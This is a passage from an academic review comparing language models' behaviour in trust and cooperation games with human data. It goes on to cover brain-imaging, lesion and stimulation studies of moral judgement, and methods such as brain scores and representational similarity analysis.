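Xie and colleagues gave these games to GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5 and smaller open models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, all from 2023 or earlier. Each model played 53 characters that GPT-4 had invented, each with a name, age, gender, job and background. GPT-4's characters sent an average of 6.9 dollars, and its choices varied with the odds much as people's did, so the researchers concluded that its trust was highly aligned with human trust.

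The dictator game suggests that most of GPT-4's apparent trust was generosity. GPT-4 sent an average of 6.3 dollars even when the receiver could return nothing. The prospect of a return added only 0.6 dollars to its gift, compared with 2.4 for people, and the difference barely reached statistical significance in a one-tailed test. A wish for equal shares can't explain the generosity either, because the average gift left the sender with 3.7 dollars and gave the receiver 18.9.

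In another pair of games, players could take a fixed sum or risk it. In one game the risk was trusting another person, and in the other it was a gamble with the same odds. Among human players, 54% were willing to trust the person and 29% to take the gamble. Among GPT-4's characters, 72% were willing to trust the person and 21% to take the gamble. GPT-4's characters also favoured trusting the person, but the gap was about twice as large as among humans. The Moral Machine studies found human preferences amplified in a similar way.

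Small changes to the prompt also affected how much the models sent. GPT-4 sent $0.55 more when the prompt described the receiver as a woman than when it didn't mention gender, and $0.21 less when it described the receiver as a man. Telling models that they must not trust the other player usually lowered the amount, but telling them to trust often did not raise it.

Xie and colleagues also had the models write down their beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing, and took this text as evidence that the amounts were not random. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) objects that such text is an unreliable guide to why a model acts, as it is to why a model reaches a moral verdict. The differences between games are better evidence, because random amounts would not change systematically with the rules.

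The other well-known early result comes from Mei and colleagues (2024), who compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with data from 88,595 people on MobLab, a platform for economic games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of fifteen studies of models in strategic games, reports that Mei and colleagues found the models' behaviour on average "statistically indistinguishable from a random human", and more considerate of the other player. Matching a random human is a fairly low standard, because people in a trust game send anything from nothing to everything, and almost any amount would be normal for somebody.

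### Repeated games and personas

A single game cannot show whether players learn from each other. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024, and compared them with 82 women who had played similar games in an earlier experiment. Senders could give 0, 4, 8 or 12 of their 12 points. Receivers also started with 12 points and could return any of the points they held.

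In the single game, the people and all three chatbots sent about half of their points. The table shows where they differed. The last two rows give the change, in percentage points, after the other player's share rose by 10 points in a six-round game.

| | People | ChatGPT-4 | Claude | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share returned, single game | 17% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| Share returned, first of six rounds | 34% | 51% | 21% | 17% |
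| Change in share sent after a higher return | +14.3 | +0.3 | −2.3 | −0.5 |
| Change in share returned after a higher gift | +3.2 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.3 |

People doubled the share they returned when they knew they would meet the same partner again, while Claude and Bard returned less. Human senders rewarded generous receivers and punished stingy ones, but the chatbots hardly reacted, and Claude sent slightly less after a higher return. When a die roll could end the game early, even the few signs of adaptation were inconsistent.

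The way Ou and colleagues collected the games may explain some of this. They asked each chatbot to play against itself, with 30 single games or five repeated games per request. The chatbot therefore wrote both players' moves and never had to respond to a partner it did not control. The 600 to 700 single games for each chatbot and persona also came from little more than 20 requests. Games from the same request probably resembled one another, so the small differences between chatbots are less certain than the significance tests suggest.

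Xie and colleagues had reported much more human-like behaviour over repeated rounds. They looked for three patterns in 16 pairs of GPT-4 characters: receivers returned more than senders had given, the share returned stayed stable, and the amounts did not fluctuate often. The first two patterns each appeared in 87.5% of the pairs, and the third appeared in all of them. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 62.5%, 56.25% and 43.75%. But two players who ignored each other and made the same moves every round would pass all three tests if the receiver returned more than a third of the tripled amount. The tests therefore don't show whether one player's choices depended on the other's, which is what Ou and colleagues measured.

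Ou and colleagues also told the chatbots to play as selfish or unselfish people. The choice of persona changed the amounts 2 to 2.5 times as much as the choice of chatbot did. In the single game, ChatGPT-4 sent 23% as a selfish player and 73% as an unselfish one. Claude's figures were 20% and 87%, and Bard's were 49% and 66%.

For comparison, the researchers sorted the human participants by how much they had given away in a separate dictator game. The selfish group returned 18% in the single trust game and the unselfish group 20%. ChatGPT-4 returned 7% when instructed to play a selfish persona and about 50% when instructed to play an unselfish one. People who gave little in the dictator game were thus almost as trustworthy as those who gave more, while the chatbot exaggerated the difference between its personas. A researcher who used such personas to simulate a varied population would get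 far too much variation in how much players return.

### The collapse of trust in two OpenAI models

In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) avoided the problem of self-play by using as the receiver a program that always returned none, half or all of the tripled amount. The models played the sender for ten rounds, with instructions to be helpful, maximise profit or seek risk. Each round was a new conversation, but the prompt included the number of rounds left and the average amount returned so far.

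The researchers divided each model's total by the most it could have earned if it had known the receiver's behaviour in advance. This maximum is 100 dollars with the receiver that returns nothing, 150 with the one that returns half and 300 with the one that returns everything. A sender that gives nothing always earns 100 dollars, so it scores 1, 0.67 and 0.33 with these three receivers respectively.

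| Instruction and model | Returns nothing | Returns half | Returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit: o1-mini | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Maximise profit: o3-mini | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Maximise profit: DeepSeek-R1 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Be helpful: o3-mini | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Be helpful: DeepSeek-R1 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Seek risk: o3-mini | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Seek risk: DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

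o1-mini and o3-mini sent almost nothing when told to maximise profit, and so earned far less than they could have. Li and colleagues describe this as a collapse in the newer GPT models' trust. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that it could test the receiver with a small amount and send more if the receiver returned some.

The collapse depended on the instruction. When prompted to be helpful, o3-mini earned slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 from both receivers that returned money. When prompted to seek risk, o3-mini sent everything in every round, even to the receiver that returned nothing. It failed to adjust to the receiver, which could produce too little trust or too much.

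A model that never sends anything also gets no evidence that this is a mistake, because the average return in its next prompt is zero, the same as with a dishonest receiver. In one o1-mini transcript, the game is called "one-shot", although the prompt gave the number of remaining rounds. Starting a new conversation each round may have encouraged this, but DeepSeek-R1 handled the same set-up. The experiment had no human participants, so it is unclear how much better people would do if told to maximise profit.

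### Results from newer models

o1-mini and o3-mini date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results do not show a general loss of trust in OpenAI's models. Affonso tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games, three of them about trust. On an index from 0 to 1, trust ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. The average was 0.57 for Anthropic's models, 0.44 for Google's and 0.40 for OpenAI's, but five of the eight OpenAI models were small "mini" or "nano" versions.

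Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its levels of trust and cooperation better than its size does. The evidence is limited for the largest models, which played each game only once against each programmed opponent. More trusting models were not always more cooperative. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.59 for trust, above the Anthropic average, but cooperated only 20% of the time in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In these games, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

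In these cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its opponent cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent defected, so at least some newer models respond strongly to a partner's behavior. In the tenth and final round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate, Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 54% to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round, compared with 10 to 20% typically for people. Trust games might not show the same pattern, because players move in turn and choose how much to send or return.

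Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, studied the receiver's side in 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. They showed each model five past exchanges and asked what share the receiver would return in a new one. A program then generated five new exchanges with that share as the average, and the model made another estimate. This continued for 30 rounds. Each estimate mixes the evidence with what the model already expected, so the estimates gradually move towards that expectation. Suppose a model expects 37% and gives that expectation a quarter of the weight. If the first exchanges show returns of 90%, its estimates will tend to fall to 77%, 67%, 59% and on towards 37%.

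GPT-4.1's predicted returns were closest to the human data, in which receivers returned 37.2% on average. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns. The predictions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two separate peaks, so an average would describe them badly.

Yan and colleagues call these expectations the models' own trustworthiness, but they prompted each model to imagine that it was a researcher predicting what another player would do. A model could expect people to return little and still return a lot itself. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 play the receiver and tried to predict its returns. The average error was 0.119 using its own expectations, 0.127 using the human data, and 0.161 using a flat starting assumption. This supports only a weak link between GPT-4.1's expectations and its behaviour, because the human data predicted its returns almost as well.

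### What a payoff means to a model

Researchers often pay human players of these games according to their choices. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, for example, selected one of each participant's ten trust-game rounds for real payment. The dollars in a model's prompt are only text, so sending $7 costs it no more than sending $3.

The amount a model sends must therefore reflect something other than a wish to keep its winnings. The model may be predicting what the character in the prompt would do, following a habit of generous answers learned in post-training, or trying to carry out an instruction such as "maximise profit". A general habit should appear in other tasks too, but a prediction about a character reveals little about how the model would act without one.

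Johnson and Obradovich (2022), in *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, tried to reward an OpenAI model of the time for its choices in a trust game. The model chose to trust more often with what they call actual incentives than in hypothetical games, though the size of the stakes made no apparent difference. They interpret the increase as a response to incentives, but it could equally be a response to the announcement of an incentive, since the wording would differ between the two conditions whether or not the reward mattered to the model.

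Models may also look more generous than people because researchers compare the models' hypothetical choices with choices people made for real money. Money can change what people do, as in FeldmanHall's shock experiment, so people who played the trust game without payment would be a fairer comparison.

A better test would use a payoff that affects the model's success at a task. For example, researchers could give the model a limited computing budget for a difficult task and let it send part of the budget to another system that might return more. Keeping the budget would improve its chances of finishing the task. When a model plays on a user's behalf, being generous means giving away someone else's money, and people may expect such an agent to behave differently from how they would.

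### Whether models recognise the game

Berg's game was published in 1995, so models may have seen it in training, just as they may have seen published moral dilemmas. Some prompts also include the game's name. One in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) begins with "Standard trust-game experiment" before explaining the rules.

Recognition of the game is hard to detect from the amounts sent because the literature contains two answers. Selfish players should send nothing, and real people send about half. A model could recall the first answer when the prompt mentions profit and the second when it describes a person. This might explain why o1-mini sent nothing and Ou's chatbots sent half, though neither study tested this explanation.

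Teo theorizes that human choices equal the textbook solution plus a correction that comes from people's limited ability to calculate. Under this theory, models retrieve only the textbook solution from their training text, so they should send nothing in a trust game, but GPT-4 sent 6.9 dollars. A study in Teo's review also found that GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, although the textbook solution is never to cooperate.

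Teo finds a "striking consistency" across the fifteen studies, in which models were fairer, more cooperative or closer to the textbook solution than people. But in the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, fairness and cooperation move a player away from that solution, so these results are opposites. The review also gives limited evidence about trust, because only Mei and colleagues' study included a trust game, and two of the fifteen studies had no human data.

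Teo's proposal to reword the games is still useful, but a stronger test would be to change the rules so that a remembered answer no longer makes sense. For example, the experimenter could halve the gift instead of tripling it. A gift of 5 dollars would become 2.50, so the sender would lose money even if the receiver returned all of it. A model that still sent half would either be repeating the usual result or be very generous, and a dictator game with the same halving would help to distinguish these explanations.

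### The human average as a standard

A model used to simulate human participants should match the distribution of human choices as well as the average. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) found that models mostly invested nothing, everything or a simple fraction of their budget, which an average would not reveal. In Ou and colleagues' single game, people and chatbots sent similar amounts on average, but people's choices varied about twice as much as each chatbot's.

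Average human behavior is a weak moral standard for trust games. A sender who gives 5 of 10 dollars and gets back 37% of the tripled amount finishes with 10.55, and the receiver with 9.45. If the sender had given everything and the receiver had returned half, each would have had 15. At the start of a repeated game, ChatGPT-4 returned 51% and people returned 34%, so the model imitated people poorly but was arguably fairer.

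But more trust is not always better. o3-mini mistakenly sent everything ten times in a row to a receiver that returned nothing. A good sender adjusts to how the receiver behaves, and researchers can test for that without human data. Yan and colleagues also argue that trust should be calibrated rather than maximised. In their study, models with more human-like expectations about returns tended to give riskier answers on a safety test (a correlation of 0.58). The other two benchmarks showed no clear relationship, so the link may be a coincidence, but it does not support the idea that more human-like players are safer.

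## What brain imaging shows about human moral judgement

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) gives indirect evidence of what happens in a player's brain during a trust game, which the amount the player sends does not show. A handful of fMRI studies of moral judgement supply most of the data and theories that researchers use to compare people's internal activity with an AI model's.

### What a scanner measures

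When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, nearby blood vessels deliver extra oxygen. Blood that carries oxygen has slightly different magnetic properties from blood that has released it, and the scanner records this difference in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions* (Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues, 2013) measured voxels of 3 by 3 by 4 millimetres every two seconds. Each of these voxels holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, so its signal is a very rough summary of their activity.

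The blood response is also slow, peaking about five seconds after the neural activity. Participants in that study read stories whose parts appeared four or six seconds apart, so the response to one part overlapped with the response to the next. Electrodes inside the brain detect activity much faster. In a review of the field, Greene and Young (2020) describe recordings in which the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, responded differently to intentional and accidental harm within a fifth of a second. An fMRI scan cannot follow events at that speed, so it usually can't show whether an emotional reaction came before or after a verdict.

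The signal means little by itself, so researchers compare conditions. For each voxel they fit an equation of the form

$$y(t) = \beta_A x_A(t) + \beta_B x_B(t) + \text{other terms} + \text{noise}$$

where $y(t)$ is the measured signal and $x_A(t)$ is the response to expect, with the delay built in, from a voxel that reacts to every story of type A. The number $\beta_A$ is how strongly the voxel did react, and the other terms cover unwanted influences such as differences between scanning sessions. The contrast between the conditions is $\beta_A - \beta_B$, which researchers then average over participants.

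These differences are tiny. In one region, Koster-Hale and colleagues found that the signal rose 0.10% above its resting level for accidental harms and 0.01% for intentional ones. Researchers therefore need many stories of each type. The contrast will reflect every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones.

### Personal and impersonal dilemmas

In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains to find out why they accept turning the trolley but reject pushing the man off the footbridge. The signal was too noisy to use those two cases alone, so the researchers needed a set of dilemmas resembling each one. They did not know which feature of the footbridge case mattered, so they "hazarded a guess", as Greene later wrote. They classed a dilemma as personal if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and did not merely deflect an existing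 threat. They classed all other dilemmas as impersonal.

According to Greene and Young, personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the medial parietal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. Impersonal dilemmas produced relatively more activity in a network that supports controlled thinking. At the time, researchers associated the first three regions with emotion, so the result seemed to support dual-process theory.

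The personal and impersonal dilemmas were not well matched. The personal set included the few easily rejected cases behind the reaction-time effect, which McGuire, Langdon and colleagues overturned in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (2009). Greene suggested that utilitarian judgements may not have taken longer overall because differences between people cancelled out. In a later experiment, these judgements were slower than others among people who rarely made them, but faster among people who often did. Moore, Lee and colleagues applied a similar reanalysis to another set of data and defended the distinction (*In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*).

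Most of this argument concerned reaction times, but the brain contrast has the same weakness. If the personal dilemmas include acts of pointless cruelty, extra activity may reflect shock at those acts rather than a conflict between emotion and calculation. A 2004 study by Greene's group avoided this problem by comparing judgements within difficult personal dilemmas. It found more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in cognitive control, when people made utilitarian judgements.

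### Reverse inference

Taking activity in an "emotional" region as a sign of emotion is an example of reverse inference, which means concluding that a mental process took place because a brain region associated with it was active. How far this is justified depends on what else activates the region. If $A$ stands for activity in the region and $E$ for emotion,

$$P(E \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(A \mid E)\,P(E) + P(A \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)}$$

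Suppose that half of all tasks involve strong emotion, and that a region is active in 80% of those. If it is active in only 10% of other tasks, activity there raises the probability that a task involves strong emotion from 50% to 89%. If it is active in 60% of other tasks, the probability rises only to 57%.

Neuroscientists now assign most of the regions from the 2001 study to the default mode network, which is active when people remember the past or imagine events. Greene and Young accept that imagination explains the network's response to personal dilemmas better than emotion does. People may picture a man falling from a bridge more vividly than a switch moving.

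This correction does not refute dual-process theory, since a vivid picture could provoke the emotion. But the scan is no longer evidence of that emotion, so the theory needs other evidence for it. A study by Shenhav and Greene provides some, because it asked people to report their emotional reactions instead of inferring them from the scan. Amygdala activity correlated with the reported reactions and predicted deontological judgements.

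### Patients with prefrontal damage

Even if brain imaging could reliably detect emotion, it would not show whether the emotion caused a moral judgement or followed from it. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied this question in six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The patients had largely normal intelligence but showed little empathy, embarrassment or guilt. If emotion only follows from moral judgements, the patients should judge as other people do. If emotion helps to produce moral judgements, the patients should differ from other people only on emotional dilemmas.

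The researchers gave 50 scenarios to the patients, to 12 healthy people and to 12 people with damage to other parts of the brain. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content, 11 were impersonal dilemmas and 21 were personal ones. Everyone or nearly everyone in the comparison groups gave the same answer to eight of the personal dilemmas, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. People disagreed on the other 13, such as whether to smother a baby to save a group.

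The patients differed from the others only on those 13, where their odds of approving the harm were 4.7 times the healthy group's and 5.4 times those of the group with other damage. On each of the 13, a larger share of the patients approved. Greene summarised the result as about five times more utilitarian judgements, but this treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of judgements. If 30% of healthy people approved of an act, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 67% of patients approved, just over twice the share.

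This is good evidence that people need an intact vmPFC to judge such dilemmas in the usual way. The comparison with other brain damage makes it unlikely that just any injury would have the same effect. The patients' rejection of the eight easy cases also shows that they had not become indifferent to harm. But the sample was very small, and the study does not establish what the vmPFC contributes.

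Koenigs and colleagues thought that the missing contribution was social emotion. Results from the ultimatum game complicate this explanation. In the game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Patients with the same damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, even though accepting would earn them money. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple account based on altered emotional responses does not seem viable. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage dulls concern for others but also makes people quick to anger when they are frustrated. That would fit both results, but it means the patients' deficit can't be described simply as a lack of emotion.

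Alternatively, the vmPFC may weigh emotional reactions against other considerations. In Shenhav and Greene's study, it was more active when people judged what was best all things considered than when they only reported their feelings or only compared outcomes. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, still described the region's precise function as underspecified.

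Damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, has the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that these patients approved of utilitarian options significantly less often than other people and showed more emotional arousal during the task. This is a problem for the idea that people refuse to push the man because they picture it vividly. Hippocampal damage also tends to impair the ability to imagine scenes, so on that account these patients should have refused less often. Either way, judgements about sacrificial dilemmas depend partly on a brain system that isn't specific to morality.

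### Decoding intentional and accidental harm

Koster-Hale and colleagues examined what information a brain region carries, as well as how active it is. They studied the regions that respond when people think about other people's thoughts, often called the theory of mind network. They located these regions in each participant by comparing brain responses to stories about beliefs with responses to stories about physical representations such as photographs and maps. The most important region for this study was the right temporoparietal junction (RTPJ), above and behind the right ear.

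Two types of story can produce the same average activity in a region but different patterns across its voxels. For example, if three voxels respond to intentional harms at levels of 3, 1 and 2, and to accidental harms at 1, 3 and 2, the average is 2 for both. The researchers divided each person's data into two halves and correlated the patterns between the halves. A region distinguishes the two types of harm if its patterns correlate more strongly within a type than between types. The table gives the results for the RTPJ, converted back to ordinary correlations.

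| Participants | Task after each story | Same type of harm | Different types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Rate the blame | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 16 | Rate how permissible the act was | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 14 | Answer a true-or-false question | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The differences are small for something called "decoding", and none of the three results would be very convincing alone. They are more persuasive together because no other region in the network distinguished the two types in any of the experiments. The wording of the stories is also unlikely to explain the results. In the first experiment, phrases such as "you had no idea" marked the accidents, but the other two used the same sentence structure for both types and changed only what the person believed, such as whether some beef was safe or rotten.

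Among the 29 people with usable ratings, those whose activity patterns in the right temporoparietal junction (RTPJ) differed more between intentional and accidental harm also judged the two more differently ($r = 0.6$). In a sample that small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. A search of the whole brain identified the RTPJ only when it was limited to the 15 participants whose ratings differed most between the two types of harm, and not when it included all 53. In a fourth experiment, the researchers found no difference between the patterns for intentional and accidental harm in 16 autistic adults, who also blamed people for accidents somewhat more than non-autistic participants did.

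The pattern appeared even in the third experiment, where nobody had to make a moral judgement. This supports the researchers' view that the RTPJ represents one input to moral judgement, not the judgement itself. This input does not seem to be used in every kind of moral judgement. *When minds matter for moral judgment* (Chakroff, Dungan and colleagues, 2015) found that brain activity encoded intent for harmful acts but not for "impure" ones such as incest. *Moral judgments of intentional and accidental moral violations* (Brown, Dungan and colleagues) made public data from this kind of task, which other researchers have since compared with activity in language models.

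### Disrupting the same region

Transcranial magnetic stimulation sends magnetic pulses through the skull to briefly disrupt activity in the brain tissue below. Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, applied it to this region (the RTPJ) before people made moral judgements in one experiment and while they made them in another. In both experiments, people relied less on what the person in the story believed. The effect was clearest for attempted harms, as when someone puts a powder in a friend's drink in the false belief that it is poison. With the RTPJ disrupted, participants judged such attempts more permissible.

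A scan cannot show that brain activity affects a moral judgement. People who spend longer thinking about a story might show more RTPJ activity and also give more weight to intentions, even if the activity had no effect on the verdict. In a stimulation experiment, the researcher decides when to disrupt the region, so neither the participant's verdict nor their interest in the story can have caused the disruption. Lesion studies share part of this advantage because the damage comes before the judgement, but researchers do not assign lesions at random. Four of the six patients with vmPFC damage had suffered a burst aneurysm and two had undergone tumour surgery, and such injuries do not follow the boundaries of a single brain region.

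Other stimulation studies broadly support a role for the temporoparietal junction, though with complications. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, used a weak electric current instead of magnetic pulses. According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, participants assigned less blame for failed attempts when the current reduced activity on the right and increased it on the left. Because both sides changed at once, the effect may not be due to the right side alone.

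Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014), in *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ*, used magnetic pulses to disrupt two brain regions. Disrupting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex led to fewer utilitarian decisions in personal dilemmas, which fits dual-process theory. Disrupting the right temporoparietal junction (RTPJ) led to fewer utilitarian decisions in impersonal dilemmas, where little depends on anyone's false beliefs. Both effects came from pulses 2.5 seconds into the decision, one of four timings tested, so they need replication. Obeso, Moisa and colleagues (2018), in *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict*, studied donations and concluded that the RTPJ signals conflict between moral and material values. A region can therefore be necessary for judging attempted harms even if it isn't used only for reasoning about beliefs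 or only for moral judgement.

### Patterns for the moral foundations

*Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (Hopp, Amir and colleagues, 2023) covered a wider range of wrongs. The researchers scanned 64 people as they judged short descriptions of acts that violated one of the five usual moral foundations or a sixth, liberty. For comparison, the participants also judged breaches of ordinary convention, such as drinking coffee with a spoon.

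Judging moral violations of all kinds produced more activity than judging breaches of social convention in much of the theory of mind network, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. But a program trained on the detailed patterns of brain activity could identify which moral foundation was violated in the case a person was judging. These patterns were spread across the cortex, and responses varied with participants' political views.

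The shared activity is hard to interpret because the moral items differed from the conventional ones in more than their moral content. UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain* reports that people took longer to judge the moral items, and longer thought of any kind could raise activity. Moral violations are also likely to be more serious and to prompt more thought about why someone acted. Conventional violations with puzzling motives would be a better control because they would also prompt thought about motives.

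UC Santa Barbara also reports the researchers' claim that the program could not have worked if all moral categories were unified in the brain. This claim goes too far, as did Yu and colleagues' similar claim about directions inside language models. The brain of someone who judged every act by perceived harm would still respond differently to a story about a flag and a story about a corpse. Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) point out that wrong acts also differ in their physical form and in whether the victim is someone else or the person who acts. The program could use any such difference that happened to correlate with a moral foundation. To rule this out, researchers could train it on some topics and test it on others, for example training on betrayals of a country and testing on betrayals of a friend.

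### The search for a moral region

Greene and Young conclude that moral judgement uses more or less the whole brain, rather than a dedicated "moral organ" of the kind some researchers once hoped to find. They argue that people classify problems as moral for reasons other than a shared brain mechanism, and compare morality to vehicles, which share a purpose although some have pedals, others sails and others nuclear reactors.

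Many of the brain regions people use in moral judgement also have non-moral uses. When people consider a rescue, the vmPFC and ventral striatum combine the number of lives at stake with the chance of saving them. People use the same circuit to value food and money. Greene and Young suggest that this may explain why people often treat the hundredth life saved as worth less than the first, since food is worth less to an animal that has already eaten. People use the temporoparietal junction to think about others' beliefs whether or not anyone has done wrong, and the default mode network supports memory and imagination.

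Later work has not found a single brain region for moral judgement either. In *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*, Hopp, Youk and colleagues trained a program to predict from brain scans how wrong people would rate an act. With the visual areas at the back of the brain left out, its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.71 on unseen data from the original 64 people, and at 0.54, 0.51 and 0.39 in three further groups. The program relied on a network spread across the brain, and its patterns partly overlapped with those for negative emotion and disgust. A pattern could be specific to moral judgement even if every region in it had other uses, but showing this would require testing it against many other kinds of judgement.

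All of these participants were told to judge something or answer questions about it. Chen et al. (2025) argue that dilemma tasks may not reflect the quick, spontaneous moral inferences of everyday life. In their study of natural viewing, moral inference shared some neural bases with social perception but also had some of its own.

If a language model's internal activity predicted activity in the right temporoparietal junction (RTPJ) while people read about intentional and accidental harm, both might simply be tracking who knew what, which readers also have to do in a detective story. Researchers would need to test non-moral stories with the same false beliefs to find out whether anything specifically moral was involved. A poor match in one region would be equally hard to interpret, because researchers know of no region whose activity a system would have to reproduce to judge as people do.

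## Comparing a model's internal activity with brain scans

Researchers can give the same short stories to a language model and to people in a scanner, but the measurements have no units in common. A scanner records blood oxygen in thousands of voxels, while a model produces thousands of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. No voxel corresponds to a particular activation. Researchers can still compare the two with a brain score, which measures how well the model's activations predict the brain's responses, or with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares how the two systems group the stories.

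### How to compute a brain score

A researcher runs each vignette through the model and saves the activations at one layer, often those for the last token. This gives a list of numbers, $x_i$, for vignette $i$. The scans give a response, $y_i$, to the same vignette in one brain region, taken a few seconds late to allow for the slow blood response. The researcher sets some vignettes aside and uses the rest to find the weights $w$ that minimise

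$$\sum_{i} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second discourages large weights, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly. The weights then give a predicted response, $w \cdot x_i$, for each held-out vignette. The brain score is the correlation between these predictions and the measured responses. Researchers usually repeat the calculation for many regions, people and layers, and report averages.

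The regression must be tested on held-out stories. DeBERTa, a model in one of the studies below, produces 1,536 activations per token, and a regression with more inputs than stories can fit its training data perfectly even if the brain responses are random. The held-out stories must also differ enough from the training stories. Suppose the training set includes a story about accidentally serving a guest rotten beef, and the test set includes the same story with the harm intended. The two share nearly all their words, so the regression could use the brain response to the first to predict the response to the second without any information about intent.

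As with human ratings, the highest score a perfect model can be expected to get is the square root of the data's reliability. For brain scans, researchers call this the noise ceiling. A score of 0.27 is about 85% of the ceiling if the reliability is 0.10 (a ceiling of about 0.32), but only 38% if the reliability is 0.50 (a ceiling of about 0.71).

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model with the brain without fitting a regression. The researcher measures how different the brain's responses are for every pair of vignettes, for example by taking one minus the correlation between the two voxel patterns, and does the same with the model's activations. The researcher then correlates the two lists of distances, usually by rank. A high correlation means that vignettes with similar patterns in the brain also tend to have similar patterns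 in the model.

Here is an invented example with four vignettes, which make six pairs.

| Pair | Brain distance | Rank | Model distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.7 | 4 | 0.7 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 6 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |

Only two pairs differ in rank, each by one place. If $d$ is the difference in rank and $n$ the number of pairs, the rank correlation is

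$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.94$$

A correlation of 0.94 is compatible with no moral similarity at all, because it could come from the wording of the stories. Suppose vignettes 1 and 2 are about a powder in a friend's coffee, and vignettes 3 and 4 are about a leaking boat. The harm is intentional in 1 and 3 and accidental in 2 and 4. If the brain and the model grouped stories by intent, the distances for pairs 1–3 and 2–4 would be small, but they are large in both. The smallest distances are between stories on the same topic, which share most of their words. A program that only counted shared words could have produced the model's distances.

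Four vignettes are also too few for a statistical test. Researchers usually check an RSA result by shuffling the vignette labels and counting how often the correlation is at least as high as the original. Four vignettes can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the lowest p-value this test can give is about 0.04.

In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) used brain scans to test how much shared wording matters. Thirty people read 108 sentences in six groups, and the sentences in each group used mostly the same words. For example, in one sentence a cameraman brings equipment to a director, and in another from the same group the director brings the cameraman to the equipment. The researchers compared activity in the brain's language network with several types of computer model, including transformers, the networks behind current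 language models.

Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, transformers matched brain activity no better than an average of word vectors, which ignores word order. Most pairs combined sentences from different groups, so the words alone were enough to tell them apart. On the 918 pairs within groups, the correlation with brain activity was −0.20 for the word average, −0.05 for the transformers and 0.07 for a model built to record who did what to whom. A negative correlation means that sentences with more similar representations in the model tended to produce less similar brain activity.

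Moral judgements of a story depend heavily on who did what to whom. "The nurse poisoned the patient" and "the patient poisoned the nurse" contain the same words, but a different person is to blame in each. RSA on stories with varied wording could give a high score to a model whose activations barely distinguished the two.

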